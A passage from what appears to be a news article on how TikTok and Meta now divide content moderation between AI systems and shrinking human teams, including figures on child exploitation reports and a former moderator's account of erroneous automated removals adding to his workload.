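TikTok says its moderators now concentrate on complex tasks that are "context-heavy but have lower prevalence". Some of these tasks will be upsetting, though others will only be difficult. Meta reserves some decisions for people, including reports to law enforcement, which are likely to involve some of the worst material on its platforms. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Meta doesn't say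 how many of these a person had viewed.

Automated mistakes also create work for the remaining moderators. Michael Nkoko, a former moderator for a Meta contractor, told Bloomberg that some of the AI's removals "just didn't make sense" and that users' appeals added to his work. He still had to meet the same daily quota. Doubtful posts are also harder to judge on smaller teams, because moderators have fewer colleagues to ask.
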